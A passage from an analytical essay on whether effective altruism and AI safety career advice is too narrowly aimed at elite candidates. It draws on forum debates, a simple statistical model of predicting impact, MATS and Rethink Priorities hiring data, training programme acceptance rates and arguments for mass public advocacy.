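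Two people in that discussion had read the advice differently, though neither had felt excluded. One, who had discovered related ideas while delivering food by bicycle, skipped anything about status or top universities, and people in the movement later offered this reader mentorship and jobs. The other had applied for dream jobs believing that the odds were about the same as for an Ivy League graduate, when they were far worse. This reader, who wrote "Maybe 80k advice worked too well", mainly needed an accurate account of the odds.

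Trying for these jobs also costs money. A commenter on *After one year of applying for EA jobs* had spent about 100 hours on applications and got a place on a research programme. The commenter could afford the search because they had more than $10,000 in savings and well-off parents they could move back in with, and thought effective altruism was losing people who had neither. Open Philanthropy paid applicants for its work tests partly for this reason. In another copy of the discussion, someone pointed out that people with science doctorates also spend months applying for ordinary jobs, so the problem is not unique to effective altruism.

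Marais, a freelance web designer, made her paid work a side project for six months while she redesigned websites for two AI safety organisations without pay, took courses and went to events. By June 2026 she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field. Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked whether the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty instead of those who could contribute most. One of Alston's career mentors was leaving because she needed an income. Marais wondered whether selecting for tolerance of uncertainty was partly appropriate, since jobs that depend on a small pool of donors are uncertain too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience called entering the field their most complicated career change.

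A newcomer from Bangalore argued in *First impressions of the EA AI safety ecosystem* (2026) that the movement's diversity efforts had focused more on race and gender than on geography, class or educational pedigree. 80,000 Hours' record fits this fairly well. The organisation warned in 2017 that it would "miss lots of great people" if it got stuck in a narrow demographic. Its remedies included writing about careers with many women in them and seeking job candidates from underrepresented groups, but none dealt explicitly with class.

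### What discouragement could cost

The commenter who described the local groups conceded that the narrow approach might still do the most good, because demoralising many people who were never going to change the world could be worth it if one person who needed a push then took a crucial job. But the approach left "a bad taste in my mouth", the commenter wrote, because a community ought to look after its members.

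lexande doubted that the approach did the most good even on those terms. Some of the people who might have had an extraordinary impact could reasonably be put off by advisers who seemed not to care what happened to those who failed. If impact is heavy-tailed, losing such people is very expensive. Suppose that the advice makes an exceptional reader 10% more effective, but drives an equally able reader out of useful work altogether. It would then have to help ten such readers to make up for each one it lost. This exaggerates the cost if the lost reader does some good elsewhere, and nobody in the debate has measured how often it happens. 80,000 Hours also saw the opposite danger, that career workshops for a broad audience could put off the people best suited to its priority paths.

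Readers who would never get a priority job can matter too. One anonymous contributor in 2020 imagined a movement that valued flight attendants and police officers who gave money and followed its ideas in their spare time, some of whom might later do the work directly. Another feared that a reputation for elitism would limit the movement's growth, and wanted the website to send people to different pages according to their ability or dedication, without offending them.

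Todd now makes a similar case for involving more people. In May 2026 he told Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost anyone could help with the transition to advanced AI, even without a technical background. His main suggestions for people who do not change careers were to donate, spread ideas and build political support. If he is right, making readers feel useless loses potential help, even from people no AI safety organisation would ever have hired.

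80,000 Hours had already conceded part of this in its 2019 review, where it said it had paid too little attention to its effect on the culture of effective altruism. It had concentrated on filling skill shortages and assumed that other groups were better placed to guide the community. Some of its outside advisers thought its influence was partly harmful. It now thought it plausible that its cultural effects would matter more in the long run than the career changes it was counting, and it began to give them somewhat more weight when choosing projects.

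Insularity may also reduce political support for AI safety. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 Transformer article about the field as a whole, argues that researchers and well-connected experts cannot match the industry's money without broad public support. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2024 survey, 17 prominent AI safety experts named being too insular among the field's biggest mistakes.

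The commentator Anton Leicht disagrees. He told Transformer that a popular movement might take up everybody's worries about AI and drop existential risk, and he fears that a badly run one would squander the experts' credibility. His objection is weaker against broader career advice, because an adviser can help more kinds of people work on existential risk without taking on other causes.

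## Can the right people be identified early, and whom does AI safety lack?

Each side relies on an assumption that evidence could disprove. Defenders of a narrow audience assume that advisers can recognise unusually promising people early in their careers, and critics assume that AI safety needs the kinds of people the advice puts off.

### What a weak sign is worth

In the lognormal illustration with σ at 2, the top 1% of people produce 37% of all impact. But an adviser cannot see future impact. She sees grades, test scores and the name of a university. Suppose that one such sign also follows a bell curve, and let ρ be its correlation with the logarithm of impact. The share of all impact that comes from the people who score highest on the sign is then

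share = 1 − Φ(z − ρσ)

where z is the cut-off for the group, 2.326 for the top 1% and 1.282 for the top 10%. Counting impact instead of heads now moves the curve of scores up by only ρσ, because people with more impact tend to score only somewhat higher on the sign.

| Correlation of the sign with log impact | Share from the top 1% on the sign | Share from the top 10% on the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
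| 0.3 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 39% |
| 1 | 37% | 76% |

A correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but it shows how much imperfect prediction weakens the case for targeting the top 1%. At that correlation, people in the top 1% on such a sign have about four times the average impact. If advice helps people in proportion to their impact, it is worth paying about four times as much to reach one of them as to reach a random person. With perfect foresight, it would be worth paying 37 times as much. Elite students probably cost more to reach, since banks and consultancies want them too, and a programme of campus staff and retreats could easily exceed the fourfold limit.

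The sign also misses most of the people the adviser is looking for. With a correlation of 0.3, about 70% of the true top 1% fall outside the top 10% on the sign.

### University names

Someone who had screened perhaps 10,000 applicants for over 50 posts at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in effective altruism, saw no link between an elite background and doing well on test tasks, getting hired or succeeding in the job. This surprised a colleague, because five of the 12 people then on the team working on the long-term future had been to universities that the colleague considered elite. For there to be no link with getting hired, about half the applicants would have had to come from such universities.

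The organisation didn't record applicants' universities, so nobody could check. The first person counted the staff instead. Of 41 people in the research and executive teams, 13 (32%) had studied or done postdoctoral work at a top-25 university, as had 5 of the 12 who managed others. The person conceded that this might undercut the original claim.

It might, depending on who applied. In the 2019 EA Survey, 22% of the respondents who named their university had been to one of the top 20. If Rethink Priorities' applicants were like them, those from elite universities were about 1.6 times as likely to be hired as the rest. If half the applicants came from elite universities, they were less than half as likely. (The two lists of universities also differ slightly.)

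The same problem affects 80,000 Hours' statement that about half the staff of EA organisations had not been to a top-20 university. A critic can point out that half the jobs went to people from elsewhere, but a defender can reply that the other half went to roughly a fifth of the movement. That would make elite graduates about 3.5 times as likely as others in the movement to have such a job. Even this higher rate would not show that elite graduates do better work, since some employers may be impressed by the university's name.

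### Tests, grades and later careers

Test scores can predict students' early performance in college quite well. Friedman and Sacerdote compared admissions records with first-year grades at several "Ivy-Plus" colleges, a group of highly selective American universities. On a common scale, SAT and ACT scores predicted first-year grades about four times as strongly as high school grades did. The scores did not underpredict the performance of students from less advantaged families. Someone looking for able people at lesser-known universities could reasonably ask for a test score.

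Careers are harder to predict. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied people who had trained as physician-scientists in a paper in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*. The information programmes had about them as applicants did not predict whether they later worked somewhere well suited to research, or how much of their effort they devoted to research there. In a more detailed dataset from two programmes, even publications during the PhD did not predict where people later worked. Neither study tests university prestige, and both follow people a selective institution had already admitted.

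The EA group at the London School of Economics scored applicants to its introductory course and then checked how they did. Its scores for academic and career promise did not predict how well people performed. Group interviews did predict performance, probably because they closely resembled the course's discussions. The sample was small, and the group measured only one term of discussion and attendance, not how people's careers went.

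### What MATS found in its own records

The most direct evidence on AI safety comes from MATS, a research fellowship that places about 120 people with mentors in each cohort. In May 2026 it analysed applications to five of its cohorts (MATS 2026). It compared coding test results, references, publication records and reviewers' scores with later outcomes, but did not examine university prestige.

The coding test helped decide who got in. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts). The analysis recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

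That may go too far. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and anyone admitted with a poor coding score probably had some other strength that made up for it. Selecting people this way can hide a real link between coding and performance, or even make it appear reversed. The test may still be good at screening out people who cannot code.

Whole applications did somewhat better. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the available information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts, although the paper's text gives the figure as less than 25%. These percentages are equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. They probably overstate how well applications predict ratings, because MATS tested each formula on the same 55 to 67 people it had used to fit it. Excluding rejected applicants has the opposite effect. Mentors'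 ratings after a few months are also only an indication of later impact.

MATS concluded that it could at best spot people unlikely to succeed, and that precise ranking within the top fifth was "largely guesswork". This matters for career advice because a minimum standard, such as 80,000 Hours' old threshold of a 5% chance of entering a priority path, can be sound even when the ranking needed to pick out the top 1% is not.

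More selective admissions did not clearly produce better fellows either. A MATS staff member wrote in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, while mentor ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently risen. But MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that average ratings stayed flat, between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, over the four most recent cohorts with data. Mentors may have raised their standards as the fellows improved, which would hide some progress.

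MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that reviewers' scores for applicants' publication records contributed most to predicting which fellows in the last two of those cohorts would go on to publish. These scores are useful for choosing among people who have already had a chance to publish, but much less useful for assessing a second-year undergraduate.

After the summer 2023 programme, someone at MATS thought it plausible that between one and five scholars were responsible for most of the impact. If so, and if nobody can identify those scholars in advance, the programme has to admit dozens of people to get them. That would be a reason to let many people try cheaply and select among them later, based on their work. MATS already does some of this. About three-quarters of its fellows continue after the first 12 weeks, according to MATS (2026), and the decision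 depends on the mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the fellow's work.

MATS and 80,000 Hours could collect better data. In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. It could follow both groups and some of the people it rejected for five years, and record which universities they had attended. Better still, it could fill a few places by lottery from everyone above a minimum standard, and have judges who don't know the fellows' backgrounds assess their later work. 80,000 Hours could do the same with the thousands of people who apply for its calls.

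### Researchers and everyone else

Even an adviser who could spot the best future researchers might be looking for the wrong people. In August 2025 a former participant in Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for students not yet at university, argued on the EA Forum that AI safety's entry routes were built for researchers, while its leaders wanted other skills more. The writer counted over 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. The writer suggested that someone at the 94th percentile in research would miss out on a research fellowship but might be at the 99th percentile in government work or advocacy, and that nobody would find out because the research fellowships made research look like the only way in.

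The writer relied partly on a survey of 25 people at a 2024 meeting for leaders in effective altruism, which David Moss and Willem Sleegers wrote up for Rethink Priorities. Respondents were asked which skills would be most valuable to recruit over five years, and they gave leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 out of 7. Government expertise, management and media experience also scored higher than many technical skills. But the question was about the whole EA movement, not AI safety, and the organisers had chosen the guests with branding and funding decisions in mind, so the survey is modest support for a claim about AI safety. The writer had also talked to leaders in the field, most of whom agreed.

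Survey respondents also estimated the lifetime impact of recruits from various groups as a multiple of that of a typical person at an EA conference, assuming equal commitment. The median estimate for undergraduates at elite universities was close to 1, perhaps because many people at those conferences come from such universities. The median was 3 for doctoral students at the top three machine learning programmes, the group that some experts in 2018 had wanted as the minimum for safety research. A significant minority put that figure at 10 or more. Respondents thought outreach to current policymakers was five times as valuable as outreach to undergraduates at top-20 universities. They had only 30 minutes for the whole survey, and several said they had felt rushed.

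They also guessed that having to take their second-choice candidate would cost an organisation, on average, about $89,000 for a junior post and $455,000 for a senior one. Leaving the post empty would cost $272,000 for the junior post or $1.45 million for the senior one. By these guesses, the second choice provides about two-thirds of the value of the first. This fits a moderate tail better than an extreme one, though it compares only the top candidates in a hiring round.

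The August 2025 post imagined two candidates for a senior management job, a researcher who had been through MATS and a technology company manager with an MBA. A hiring manager who disagreed with part of the post replied that they would choose the researcher, who could learn to manage people, because the other candidate could not easily learn enough to make good technical decisions. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service said much the same. The post's writer replied that this had changed their mind.

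But the hiring manager also gave the critics some support. Four successful hires had looked less committed to the movement on paper, and a CV reader who missed what made them stand out might have passed over two or three of them. Everyone in the field knows what MATS is, but far fewer can judge a career in public health or insurance.

### Experienced people who cannot get in

Before reporting in 2026 on the 13 professionals struggling to enter AI safety, the researchers held 25 new interviews, 18 with experienced people trying to get in and seven with organisation leaders and recruiters. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. One interviewee routinely saw at least 20 candidates in each hiring round who looked immediately qualified, yet the researchers also heard of posts that stayed empty for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for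 a job managing a small team.

Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events an applicant had attended. An adviser can teach this in an afternoon, and to many more people than the top 1%. Other employers had better reasons for caution. One found that people with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. Most of the applicants interviewed had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they may be more frustrated than the average applicant.

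In the replies, somebody with over 20 years in public health said that several people had called former government employees too rigid for AI safety. Another reader, who had worked in financial and professional services, said those industries accept the occasional bad hire and worry more about leaving a post unfilled. That comparison is only partly fair, because a bad hire does more damage in an organisation of eight people than in a bank.

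Critics can point out that the field lacks leaders with years of experience, and that selecting brilliant undergraduates will not fill this gap soon. But that doesn't mean the field is short of average graduates. For example, money for new organisations is available, while founders are scarce and few people could run a new organisation well. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, Coefficient Giving has a list of dozens of organisations it would like someone to start and offers early grants of $200,000 to $2 million.

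80,000 Hours now tells readers that many US government jobs in national security require less technical skill than they might expect, and that clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more.

### Places on training programmes

AI safety training programmes have many more applicants than places, which suggests that the field doesn't lack promising beginners. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 5.7% received offers. The rate was 6.4% for people who chose the empirical research track and 3.8% for those who chose policy and strategy, though applicants could choose several tracks. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites acceptance rates of about 3% to 10% at selective full-time programmes, about 20% at part-time remote ones, and 1.6% for an Anthropic fellowship.

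MATS was not short of mentors either. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to accept 80. When places are this limited, extra applicants mostly add to the number turned away. They help only if some are better than the people who would otherwise have got in and MATS can identify them. This is the defenders' strongest evidence about what the field needs, though it applies to research training and not to management or advocacy.

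The entrants are more varied than the word "elite" suggests. MATS says that prior experience in machine learning is helpful but not required, and that many successful fellows come from mathematics, physics, policy research or security studies. About half are from outside the United States or otherwise count as international. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 35% of applicants to the cohort before summer 2026 were at bachelor's level and 28% at doctoral level. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and that they did better than newcomers, mainly in the early stages. That 26% excludes anyone who gave up after a first rejection.

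BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* describes a much wider programme, a free 25-hour course for professionals who want to redirect their skills, people heading into technical or governance jobs, and serious newcomers. Recent groups have included teachers and lawyers, and BlueDot tells people who are unsure whether they fit to apply anyway.

The two programmes' results are hard to compare. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and about 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months. Yet its *Technical AI Safety* says only that hundreds of the more than 10,000 people it has trained now work on making AI go well. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500, so the 25% must refer to a smaller group or a looser definition of impact. Neither organisation compares its alumni with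 similar people who did not take part, and many MATS fellows would presumably have entered the field anyway.

Admission can also create some of the success it seems to predict, because it gives participants advantages that equally able people who were not admitted don't get. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their skills, but 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor.

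The number of routes for non-researchers has grown since the August 2025 post, so the old count of three is out of date, although the new programmes are small. ML4Good (2026), which runs short residential courses, added a governance and strategy track for groups of about 20. Larkin lists a GovAI fellowship track in London for people in communications, policy, operations and programme management, and another fellowship for senior security professionals.

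Finding out whom AI safety lacks would require employers to publish how long each kind of post stays empty, how many applicants pass the work test, and how much worse the second choice is than the first. If posts stay empty because almost nobody passes, the defenders are right that the field needs a few rare people. If many pass and only one gets the job, the field lacks money and managers. If good people are rejected at the CV stage because employers don't understand their experience, the critics are right that the field draws on too narrow a pool, and better advice and better hiring would help.

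### Projects for millions

Public advocacy is one kind of AI safety work that plainly needs large numbers of people. In his article of 25 November 2026, Wiblin argues that most people in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but do not yet treat it as one of the most important issues. If they did, and their governments knew, he thinks a good outcome would be much more likely. The projects he lists include people telling friends and colleagues candidly about their worries, speaking up on social media, and writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives.

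Politicians respond to how many voters care about an issue, so each additional voter who writes to them adds weight, and an eminent researcher has only one vote. Wiblin similarly argues that AI professionals are far too few to show on social media what ordinary people think, and that they could seem more numerous only by deceiving people.

Contributions to research add up differently, because everyone can use the best method anybody finds, and the hundredth-best is worth little. Suppose only the best result counts and the quality of results is lognormal. Doubling the number of researchers from 100 to 200 then raises the typical best result by about 60% if σ is 2, but by only 13% if σ is 0.5. So adding researchers helps too, especially when nobody can tell in advance who will succeed, but each one needs a salary and perhaps a mentor, whereas a letter to a senator takes an evening.

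Extra political support may achieve nothing until it passes a threshold. Democrats won big in the 2026 congressional elections, and 80,000 Hours called AI perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash. But Wiblin did not expect strong AI legislation yet, because its supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto.

Wiblin says at the start of the article that most people cannot switch to working on AI risk full time, and his suggestions are for them. The article is a good answer to readers who have concluded that they are no use to AI safety. But it doesn't offer the better job advice that lexande wanted, so a programmer or nurse would still need help from somebody else to choose a career.

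Mass politics creates some careers, for organisers, campaigners and people who can draft laws. *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* estimates that putting safety ideas into practice receives less than 10% as much funding as research, and says that few teams can turn technical ideas into enforceable standards. The effectiveness of broad appeals like Wiblin's is easier to test than most claims in this dispute. A campaign could choose congressional districts at random, ask its supporters there to contact their representatives, and compare those representatives' later statements and votes with those of other representatives.
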